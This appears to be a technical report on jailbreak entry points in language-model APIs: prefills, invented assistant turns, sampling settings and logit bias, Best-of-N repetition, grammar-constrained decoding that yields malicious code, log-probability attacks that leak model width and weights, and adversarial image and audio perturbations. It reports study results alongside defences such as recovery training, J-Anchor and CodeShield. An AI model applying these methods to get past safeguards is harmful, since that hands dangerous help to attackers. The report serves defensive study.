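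any-strategy rate = share of requests for which at least one of the 115 prefills succeeds

best-strategy rate = share of requests for which the single best strategy succeeds in at least one of its five variants

They compared these with a baseline in which they sent each request 115 times without a prefill.

On the any-strategy measure, nearly every model came close to 100%. The main exception among the large recent models was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75%. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gpt-oss-120B and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. For some models, repeated attempts account for part of these success rates. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests without a prefill, so prefills could add at most 17 percentage points to its any-strategy rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking and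 Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently when there was no prefill.

Within most model families, the any-strategy rate hardly changed with size, and in one, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the larger models were easier to attack. Struppek and colleagues think training data and methods matter more than the number of parameters.

#### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its final answer, and an attacker can place a prefill at the start of either part. The researchers mostly prefilled the reasoning. In successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen models, most of the harmful content appeared in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. The researchers counted these responses as successes because the content was usually well organised and detailed. This is the right way to count them when the attacker runs the model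 locally and can read everything it produces, but a hosted service that withholds the raw reasoning would show the caller only the refusal.

gpt-oss-120B resisted this approach, with an any-strategy rate of 25%. When the researchers made it skip its reasoning and placed the prefill in the final answer, the rate rose to at least 99%. The model's resistance to prefills therefore depended heavily on having a chance to reason about the request.

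Skipping the reasoning also made gpt-oss-120B less capable. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, was 96.2% without a prefill and between 10 and 54 percentage points lower with almost every strategy. This loss is a weak safeguard, because many harmful requests call for factual knowledge rather than long calculation. A prefill designed for this model, which imitated the way it normally assesses a request, also avoided most of the loss. It succeeded on 92.2% of the requests and reduced the score by only 4.8 points. A similar approach raised the best-strategy success rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking by 22.4 points to 54.8%, and cutting its reasoning short afterwards raised it to 83.8%. Qwen3-Next lost little or no mathematical ability under most strategies.

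The researchers also compared the harmful answers with those from copies of the same models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled answers in 86.9% of comparisons for gpt-oss-120B, but the edited copies' answers in 85.8% and 92.2% for the two versions of Qwen3-Next. How useful a prefill is to an attacker who has the weights therefore varies by model.

Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and most of the requests were general questions that took little reasoning. The results show that the models try to help, but not that they give competent help with a difficult technical project.

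#### Why success rates differ between studies

Kwon got four small models to comply with 95% to 100% of harmful requests by using one short prefill on each. Struppek and colleagues tested generic prefills of the same kind on six large recent models and succeeded on an average of only 19.6% of requests, even with five variants. Different judging methods probably explain some of the gap, since Kwon counted every reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. They can't explain most of it, because a content check found coherent harmful material in 94% of those replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Differences between the models are the more likely explanation, since Kwon's were small and mostly from 2024, and developers have improved safety training since then. If so, the newer models' safety training affects more than the first few tokens of a reply, although attackers can still get past it with more elaborate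 prefills.

Success also depends on the number of attempts. The best of the 23 strategies averaged a 73.7% success rate across the six models, while the any-strategy rate was near 100% for five of them. The higher rate applies to an attacker who can make 115 attempts at every request unnoticed, as the owner of a local copy can.

Tests on hosted models should give lower rates than these, even where the provider accepts prefills. A provider can suspend an account that sends many harmful requests. Its external filters may also catch many of the 179 requests, since most concern the kinds of weapons that Anthropic's filters target. A low rate on a hosted model could therefore be due to good filters, few tries or a weak prefill, so it wouldn't by itself show that the model resists prefills.

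### Defences against prefills

The obvious remedy for shallow alignment is to train a model on replies that start badly and then recover. Qi and colleagues built 256 such examples, each with a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In half of the cases they left out the harmful part, and in the other half its length was a random number of tokens up to 100. The training raises

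P(refusal | x, h_1, …, h_k)

for many values of k, where ordinary safety training covers mainly k = 0. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers so that it would keep its normal behaviour. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
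| Greedy coordinate gradient, same 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General usefulness barely changed, with the model's answers beating a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The training helped most against prefills, which closely resemble the training examples. It helped less against greedy coordinate gradient attacks, and the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. All the prefills in this test were shorter than the longest ones in the training data, so the results don't show how the model would handle a prefill of several hundred tokens.

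Recovery training has the advantage of being stored in the weights, so it comes with every downloaded copy. Other defences run alongside the model while it generates. One is a monitor that reads the model's internal state at the end of the request, which a prefill can't change. Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request in its test set with no false alarms on ordinary instructions. It was much less reliable on differently worded harmful requests, which it scored only 0.49 on average, and it wrongly flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Training it on more varied examples helped it catch more of the harmful requests but raised that false-alarm rate to 64%.

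In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) describe a defence that also acts on the reply. They tracked signals of harmfulness and refusal inside several models as a prefill grew longer. Both weakened, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the prefill, it had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal was still detectable.

J-Anchor records both signals just before the reply starts. If neither is high enough to suggest a risky request, it does nothing. Otherwise, it sets a target for the refusal signal and makes up any shortfall as the model reads the prefill and writes its answer. In simplified form:

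target = ρ × max(refusal signal before the reply, harmfulness signal before the reply)

correction = max(target − current refusal signal, 0)

The constant ρ sets the strength of the intervention. The method needs no further training, although its designers chose ρ separately for each model. They compared it with other defences, including Any-Depth Alignment, which runs safety checks while the model generates text. For Any-Depth Alignment, the table shows results for the version that learns from labelled examples. The attack columns use the 313 StrongREJECT requests with a short prefill, and the refusal columns use 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

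| Model | Attack success, no defence | Any-Depth Alignment | J-Anchor | Harmless requests refused, no defence | Any-Depth Alignment | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 60.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 40.8% | 6.4% |

Both defences stop most of the attacks, but Any-Depth Alignment made Gemma and Qwen refuse harmless requests far more often. J-Anchor also withstood prefills of 500 tokens, with at most 2.5% of attacks succeeding on these three models. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, 11.5% succeeded.

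These results come from modest-sized models, and the Qwen models had reasoning switched off. On Gemma, pushing the internal state in random directions worked almost as well as restoring the refusal signal, so the method's success there doesn't confirm the theory behind it. On the other models, 34.5% to 49.5% of short prefill attacks still succeeded after random changes, which is better evidence that the refusal signal matters.

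As with external filters, a person who downloads the weights to get harmful answers can simply run the model without a monitor or J-Anchor.

### Controls that Anthropic has removed

A provider can also refuse prefills. In 2024 Qi and colleagues pointed out that Claude's API allowed them and that attackers could exploit this. Anthropic ended support for prefills with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. A week earlier it had finished testing structured outputs, a feature that makes a reply follow a format set by the developer, so developers already had a replacement for the main legitimate use of prefills.

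In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the prefill as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". It presents the prefill's removal only as part of a change to the API and does not say outright that misuse was the reason, but that seems a fair inference.

The API changed, but the model can still continue a prefill. Anthropic still lets the model that audits Opus 4.6 use prefills in internal tests, because they help draw out information about Opus 4.6. Anthropic tells the scoring model that behaviour produced this way does not represent an opportunity for real misuse. Prefills remained available on some older Claude models, and Struppek and colleagues noted in February that several providers' APIs supported them.

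Anthropic has since removed two related controls from some models. It first removed the option to switch off reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, always reason before answering. Claude Opus 5, released in July, still accepted the setting except at the two highest effort levels, but Opus 5.5 rejects it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 offers a partial substitute, which turns off reasoning at the start of a reply at all but the highest effort levels.

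The other control was forced tool use, which lets a caller require the model to reply with a tool call, sometimes to a specific tool. Such a reply can't open with a written refusal, so the setting has some of the effect of a short prefill. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have rejected it since 1 September, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 began rejecting it later that month.

Anthropic's release notes and *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explain how to adapt to these two removals but give no reason for them. The results for gpt-oss-120B suggest one possible benefit, since that model resisted prefills far better when it could reason. Whether the same holds for Claude is unknown, and Anthropic may have had engineering reasons unrelated to misuse.

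### Invented assistant turns

Even without prefills, a caller can invent complete earlier replies in which the model appears to have helped with something harmful. Because models tend to continue a text consistently, these invented replies make further harmful help more likely. The caller has less control than with a prefill, because the model generates the beginning of its new reply.

Anthropic says in the system card that Opus 4.6 is still vulnerable to falsified histories of this kind, though less so than other models. The card gives no success rate, so the size of the difference is unclear. After the API change, Anthropic instructed its auditing model to rely more on invented turns and less on unfinished replies, which brought the tests closer to what an outside caller could do.

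Two other Anthropic evaluations give some idea of how much the history matters. Both looked for conversations in which a user gradually persuades Claude to do something it would have refused at the start. In conversations that users had rated or classifiers had flagged, this happened less often with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. When each Opus model instead wrote the next reply in existing conversations where Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 had misbehaved, Opus 4.6 gave in about as often as Opus 4.5.

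In the second evaluation, an Opus model received a conversation history that another model had written, much as it would in an attack with invented turns. Resistance to gradual persuasion may be less useful when the history already shows the model as persuaded. However, the histories were real conversations, not forgeries designed to manipulate the model, so this is only indirect evidence about an attack.

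A provider could rule out invented turns by keeping each conversation on its own servers. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic began testing message threads, a feature that stores conversations this way to make requests smaller and replies faster. The feature is optional, so a caller can still invent a history by sending the whole conversation in the usual way.

### Edits around a reasoning block

Anthropic does check one part of the history. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block". The caller can't read the block but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning. A caller used to be able to change the text before the block and still return the block intact.

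Anthropic explains in its help-centre article *Preserved thinking* that such edits could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning. The company says it stops them to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It says that people do this without permission on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can gain new capabilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

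According to Anthropic's developer documentation *Preserved thinking*, the API compares the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message with those in place when Claude produced a thinking block. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. In that case, Claude answers without seeing the reasoning in those blocks.

A block also works only with the model that produced it and certain others. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, for example. This limits attempts to carry reasoning from an advanced model to a less capable one with weaker safeguards. On four of the newest models, blocks work only in the account that created them or a linked one, which makes it harder to continue saved conversations after Anthropic bans an account.

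Anthropic introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. By default, it applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 follow the same rule. The check covers every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released on 9 November.

Some honest developers also edit histories, for example to shorten old turns, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic now offers ways to do each of these without invalidating the reasoning blocks. But a developer who deletes a malicious instruction from the history must also delete every later reasoning block, so Claude loses that reasoning.

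The check protects only the reasoning, so it does not verify that the conversation took place. If a history has no reasoning blocks, the API has nothing to compare. Anthropic tells developers that they can add a turn written by another company's model as ordinary text, and that Claude's earlier blocks will stay valid if the new turn goes at the end. An attacker can use the same method to add an assistant turn that no model wrote.

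## Sampling settings, logit bias and returned probabilities

A caller who can't write the opening words of a reply may still be able to influence how the software picks them. The model supplies only the logits, and a few settings determine how the software draws each token from them. Many APIs have let callers choose those settings.

### From logits to a token

Let z_i be the logit of token i and T the temperature. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

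p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A high temperature brings the scores closer together, while a temperature near 0 puts almost all the probability on the top token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A logit bias is a number that the caller adds to one token's logit before the softmax to make that token more or less likely.

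Sampling settings and logit bias change what the model writes, so they can directly help with a jailbreak. Returned log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities p_i, don't affect the output and mainly leak information about the model.

Suppose a model responding to a harmful request has only three possible first tokens. One begins a refusal and has a logit of 4, one begins a compliant answer and has a logit of 1, and the third begins something else and has a logit of 0.

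| Setting | Refuse | Comply | Other | At least one compliant start in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 38% |
| Temperature 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% | 83% |
| Temperature 1, bias of −100 on the refusing token | 0% | 73.1% | 26.9% | over 99.9% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the temperature more than triples the chance of a compliant start, and the logit bias makes compliance the most likely outcome. Top-p has the opposite effect here, because the refusing token alone has more than 90% of the probability and the software discards the other two. A provider that fixed such a setting for everyone would remove some rare harmful answers, but would also make replies to ordinary requests less varied.

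The example is simplified. Real vocabularies have many tokens that can open a refusal, so banning one moves probability to the others as well as to compliance. A model may also begin to comply and then refuse a sentence later, although shallow safety alignment makes that less likely. A logit bias is also a cruder tool than a prefill because it applies at every position in the reply, not just the first. Banning a common word therefore distorts everything that follows, and a large positive bias makes the model repeat one token over and over.

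### Varied settings and repeated tries

In early work on this entry point, Huang and colleagues varied the sampling settings themselves (*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, 2023). In Qi and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, varying the settings worked about as often as a 40-token prefill. Recovery training made both attacks much less successful, which suggests that they exploited much the same weakness at the start of the reply.

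Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed that an attacker hardly needs the sampling settings. Their program randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request, sends it, and has another model judge the reply. It repeats this with new random changes until it gets a harmful reply or has used up N tries. The researchers tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and checked by hand every reply the judge flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it gave any information relevant to the request, even incomplete information.

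With 10,000 tries per request at temperature 1, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, since an attacker would do the same. A single unmodified request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most successes on the GPT and Claude models came early. The first 100 tries succeeded on 41% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o, where the run cost $9.

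#### Where the variation comes from

The attack still worked at temperature 0, when the software always takes the top token, because random changes to the prompt supply most of the variation it needs. When Hughes and colleagues reran it at that setting, success rates fell by only 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between. Without the prompt changes, 500 tries at temperature 0 achieved little more than a single try. At temperature 1, varied prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the same number of tries with the unmodified prompt, depending on the model.

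The successful prompts did not work reliably when the researchers sent them again. At temperature 1, they produced harmful replies from 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most either kept working or stopped working altogether. The researchers found no pattern linking particular changes to particular requests. A provider would therefore gain little by collecting and blocking successful prompts, because new random variants would work just as well.

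*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact way to calculate success over N tries from a stored set of replies. If the tester has M replies to a request and k of them are harmful, a random selection of N includes at least one harmful reply with probability

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With 100 stored replies of which 5 are harmful, ten tries succeed 41.6% of the time, and the expected number of tries until the first success is (M + 1)/(k + 1), or about 17. The formula always describes the stored replies correctly. It describes an attacker's chances only if the tries really differ, and the difference has to come from random changes to the prompt or from randomness in the model or its defences. If the prompt is fixed and the temperature is 0, a hundred replies are close to being one reply counted a hundred times.

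#### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with a power law:

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates of 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000 imply that b is about 0.28. If the same curve continued, 100,000 tries would succeed on about 88% of requests. The researchers tested this kind of forecast by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 tries and predicting the rate at 10,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points, and the forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models.

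A slow, regular rise of this kind can appear even if each try is an independent draw with a fixed chance of success. Suppose half of the requests succeed 10% of the time per try and the other half 0.1% of the time. The overall rate is 33% after 10 tries, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. The easy requests usually succeed within a few dozen tries and the hard ones often take hundreds or more, so the average climbs much more gradually than the rate for any single request. Real test sets contain requests of widely varying difficulty, and Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others.

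*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is clean. It also finds that the limited size of the test sets could produce the exponential growth that Halder and colleagues (2026) claim occurs at large N. With only 159 requests, a few hard ones eventually determine the shape of the curve. The dispute matters mainly for extrapolation. The measured rates hold whichever curve is right, but a forecast for a million tries would be much less reliable than one for 10,000.

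Combining entry points can also reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. Hughes and colleagues placed 100 invented exchanges, in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On their own, these examples succeeded 6.3% of the time. Together with random variation, they cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

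Pricing, like the risk of a suspended account, affects how attractive repeated attempts are to an attacker. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories, including biology, where it measures few false positives. Such refusals remain free in other categories, which is fair to honest developers but also means that attackers pay nothing for a failed attempt.

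### Output formats that exclude a refusal

Developers often need a reply that another program can read, and some APIs let them supply a formal grammar that the reply must follow. At each step the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

P_G(y_t | x, y_before_t) = P(y_t | x, y_before_t) / (total probability of all permitted tokens)

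If a grammar had excluded the refusing token in the three-token example, the chance of compliance would have been 73%, the same as with the bias of −100. But a grammar adjusts its restrictions at every position, so it doesn't damage the rest of the reply the way a fixed bias can.

Earlier attacks of this kind needed a grammar built for each harmful request. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that an ordinary programming-language grammar is enough. A model asked for malicious software would normally refuse in English, but the grammar blocks this because an English sentence is not a valid program. The model has to write some kind of code, and it has had little safety training in how to refuse in code.

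The researchers tested ten models on 502 requests for malicious code from two test sets, RMCBench and MalwareBench. They ran five models themselves and reached the other five through commercial APIs. Another language model judged each reply. The attack success rate is the share of replies with harmful content, and the stricter malicious rate is the share with code that would do what was requested. These are the results for the API models on RMCBench.

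| Model | Attack success, no grammar | Attack success, with grammar | Malicious rate, no grammar | Malicious rate, with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 55.5% | 26.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.8% | 53.5% | 26.9% | 39.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 14.8% | 66.3% | 13.7% | 31.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15.4% | 84.6% | 13.4% | 56.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 85.5% | 17.4% | 64.3% |

Across both test sets, the grammar raised the average attack success rate from 22.0% to 67.4% on the API models and from 54.9% to 81.8% on the others. The second increase is smaller largely because those older models already complied often without the grammar. On MalwareBench, GPT-5 produced something harmful for 50.1% of the requests under the grammar, but working malicious code for only 19.1%, up from 4.1% without it.

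GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had one way to decline in code, which was to write an empty placeholder. When Zhang and colleagues excluded that placeholder from the grammar, the attack success rate against GPT-5 on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. They conclude that a safe response in code must not depend on one fixed pattern that an attacker can rule out.

The CodeShield defence trains a model on a ranking of three responses to each malicious request. A written refusal comes first, harmless code unrelated to the request second, and malicious code last. Because the harmless code comes from a large, varied collection, an attacker can't easily exclude all of it without also excluding structures that malicious programs need.

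On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ordinary safety training, which rewarded only written refusals, cut the average attack success rate without a grammar from 28.4% to 5.4%. With a grammar, the rate was still 77.4%, compared with 83.1% for the original model. CodeShield cut the rate with a grammar to 5.6%, with a small loss of performance on ordinary programming tasks. This is good evidence for the researchers' explanation, because the model had learned to refuse but lost that ability when it could no longer write English.

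Zhang and colleagues tried the defence only on three models of seven or eight billion parameters. When designing it, they ruled out input filters, arguing that a developer can't impose them on local copies and that they slow down an API. A provider that accepts the delay could still screen the finished code. The results concern program code, where an English refusal has almost no place, whereas many structured replies include a free-text field in which a model can refuse as usual. The researchers tested no Claude models, so their figures don't measure the risk of the structured outputs that Anthropic offers in place of prefills.

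A format specification can influence a model as well as limit its output. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that the names a developer gives to the fields in a required format can change how well a model performs. That effect is harmless, but a provider that screens only the messages would miss any influence that comes through the format.

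### Model dimensions from returned probabilities

Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), cited by Hughes and colleagues, used log-probabilities to guide a random search for tokens that jailbreak a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used log-probabilities to measure closed models and copy one layer of their weights.

The attack depends on how a model computes its logits. Most of the network turns the text into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width, typically a few thousand. A final matrix W then converts those h numbers into one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary, of which there may be 100,000:

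z = W × (hidden state)

An API does not show z. It shows log-probabilities for perhaps the top five tokens, and each of these includes a term that depends on all the logits at once. The first step is to get rid of that term. The attacker picks a reference token R, usually the most likely one, and adds a bias b to another token i, large enough to lift it into the top five. The API then returns

L_i = z_i + b − S
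L_R = z_R − S

where S is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax. Subtracting one from the other removes S:

z_i − z_R = L_i − L_R − b

The three-token example can serve as a check on the formula. Let R be the refusing token, with a logit of 4, and i the third token, with a logit of 0. A bias of 10 on i makes S 10.0026, so the API returns −0.0026 for i and −6.0026 for R. The formula gives −0.0026 + 6.0026 − 10 = −4, which is the true difference between the logits.

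When each query returns five log-probabilities, the attacker can measure four tokens against the reference per query. Measuring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries for one prompt. The attacker repeats this for many other prompts and stacks the resulting lists into a matrix.

The rank of that matrix, meaning the number of its rows that are not combinations of the others, reveals the hidden width. In a model with four tokens and a width of 2, one prompt might give the logits (0, 1, 2, −1), measured against the first token, and a second might give (0, 3, 1, 2). A third might give (0, 5, 5, 0), which is twice the first list plus the second. Every further prompt will give a combination of the first two, so the rank stays at 2 however many prompts the attacker adds. For a real model, the rank stops rising after a few thousand prompts, and its final value is h.

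Because of rounding errors, no list is ever an exact combination of others, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. They tested the method on six open models whose widths were known, and for five of them its estimate was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 rather than the nominal 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

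The same calculation recovers W, except for an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns. OpenAI gave permission to try the attack on five of its models and confirmed the resulting widths.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
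| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues withheld the widths of two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Using nearly 6,000 sets of outputs, they saw the singular values drop between 4,600 and 4,650, but chose 4,096 because developers often use powers of two and faulty outputs would only raise the measurement. From the width they guessed that the model used about seven billion parameters for each token, though it could have many more in total if only part of the network is active at a time.

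#### How much the leak matters

A copied final layer is only a small part of a model and is of little use alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of copying it and no obvious way to copy the layers beneath it. They considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted exact weights from a deployed language model, and because two ordinary-looking features made it possible.

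Finlayson and colleagues went further and recommended that providers leave the features in place. The set of outputs that a model can produce works as a signature, which changes when the final layer changes. If the probabilities shift but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A customer could therefore detect an unannounced change to the system prompt without being able to read the prompt. An auditor could also catch a company that sells access to someone else's open model under another name, unless the company had first altered the final layer, even slightly.

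The same measurements also help with other attacks, which weakens the case for leaving everything open. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, knowing the model's signature cuts the number of queries needed for a full set of probabilities from about 25,000 to 800. Full probabilities make it easier to train an imitation of the model, and Morris and colleagues (2023) had already used them to reconstruct hidden prompts. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge both uses but regard them as known threats, and say their method only reduces the number of queries required.

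#### Changes to the APIs

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The researchers say only that the companies added defences like those proposed in their paper, which either prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper proposes several, each with a drawback. A provider can remove logit bias or replace it with a list of banned tokens, which some developers would find too limited. It can add noise to the logits, which may make the model less useful. It can also add extra dimensions filled with noise, so that the model appears wider than it is.

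Removing log-probabilities while keeping logit bias gives only partial protection. An attacker can raise a token's bias step by step until that token becomes the top choice, and the bias needed reveals its logit. The best version of this attack takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returns five log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the extra queries for protection. Banning the use of both features in the same request has a similar effect but still lets honest developers use each one separately.

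### Sampling settings in late 2026

Anthropic has closed most of this entry point on its newer models, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. The model does not accept a temperature, top-p or top-k, but callers who send one are not always told. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says it silently ignores all three settings for Opus 4.7 and still returns an answer. On Amazon's cloud service, users of the coding tool Cursor got an error because Cursor was still sending a temperature, as its staff explained in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

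Silent removal of a setting can mislead researchers as well as attackers. Someone who tests Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1 is running the same test twice, and any difference between the results is due to chance.

OpenAI also restricts temperature for GPT-6, although its request format still includes an option for log-probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model can change the sampling settings and read every logit.

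Removing temperature control stops an attacker from making all unlikely openings more likely at once, but it does much less against repeated tries. The default setting still leaves some randomness, and the Best-of-N results at temperature 0 show that varied prompts can work without sampling randomness. External filters and limits on suspicious accounts are better suited to stopping repeated tries because they apply however the attacker produces the variation.

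Sampling settings can also interfere with safeguards unrelated to refusals. On 3 November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from three more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, now carries a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies it as machine-written. It added that Sonnet 4.6's text might lack the watermark if the caller changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives the same warning for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

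A likely reason is that a text watermark is usually a faint statistical pattern in the choice of tokens, and changing how the software chooses tokens can weaken it. The caller needs no jailbreak and may not know the watermark exists. A developer who raises the temperature to get livelier product descriptions could remove it by accident. The warning does not cover Opus 4.7 or any later model, which fits with Anthropic having removed the settings that cause the problem.

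## Image and audio inputs

A provider can withdraw prefill or the temperature setting because developers can usually manage without them. Image and audio inputs are harder to do without. The garden centre's customer has to send a photograph to get a yellowing leaf diagnosed, and a voice assistant needs a microphone. These inputs can also come from people who never deal with the provider, since a user may pass a model a picture or recording that someone else made.

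### From pixels and sound to vectors

A language model doesn't calculate with words. It looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for every entry in the vocabulary, and calculates with those. A picture gets its vectors another way. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the usual design in open models. An encoder such as CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, turns the picture into numbers that summarise its content. A smaller network, the projection, converts these into vectors of the kind the language model gets from its table:

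v_1, …, v_m = projection(encoder(picture))

The model then reads these m vectors alongside the text.

An attacker can adjust an image more finely than text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a text can hold one of 100,000 vectors and nothing in between, so the attacker has to try many token swaps to find a useful one. The brightness of a pixel can change a little at a time, and each small change slightly shifts the vectors and the probabilities of the reply. An attacker with the weights can therefore compute a gradient, which gives the most useful direction of change for every pixel at once.

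In 2023 this difference was large in practice. Carlini and colleagues tried two text-search methods on Vicuna, an open model with safety training, and let each method change up to 30 tokens. The better one produced the chosen toxic words at most 8% of the time, while altered pictures easily drew toxic text from comparable open models. The researchers warned against taking comfort from the 8%, because the same search methods also missed harmful inputs that were certain to exist. (Stronger gradient attacks on text came later and belong with direct access to the weights.)

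Older voice assistants transcribe speech and pass the text to an ordinary language model. Newer ones take in the sound itself, and *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by design. Most of the models it covers project continuous features of the sound into the language model, much as is done with pictures. Others replace each short stretch of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so that the model receives audio tokens, and one combines the two methods. A codebook blocks the gradient an attacker would use to craft the sound, because a tiny change in the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same. But the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation for that step when computing the gradient, so a codebook makes the attack harder without preventing it.

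### Small changes to a picture

The usual attack adds a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to the pixels. Let I be the original picture, t the user's text, r the reply the attacker wants and δ the perturbation. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

−log P(r | t, I + δ), with |δ_j| ≤ ε for every colour value j

The limit ε keeps the altered picture looking much like the original. Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so under a limit of 16/255 a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. The attacker computes the gradient, moves every value a little in the direction that helps the attack, brings any that exceed the limit back within it, and repeats.

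Changes too small to notice can still control a reply because so many values can be changed at once. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that changing one value by the full allowance lowers the quantity above by 0.0001 on average. If the effects added up, changing all the values would lower it by about 15, which would make the wanted reply more than three million times as likely. Real effects don't add up so neatly, so this is only a rough illustration.

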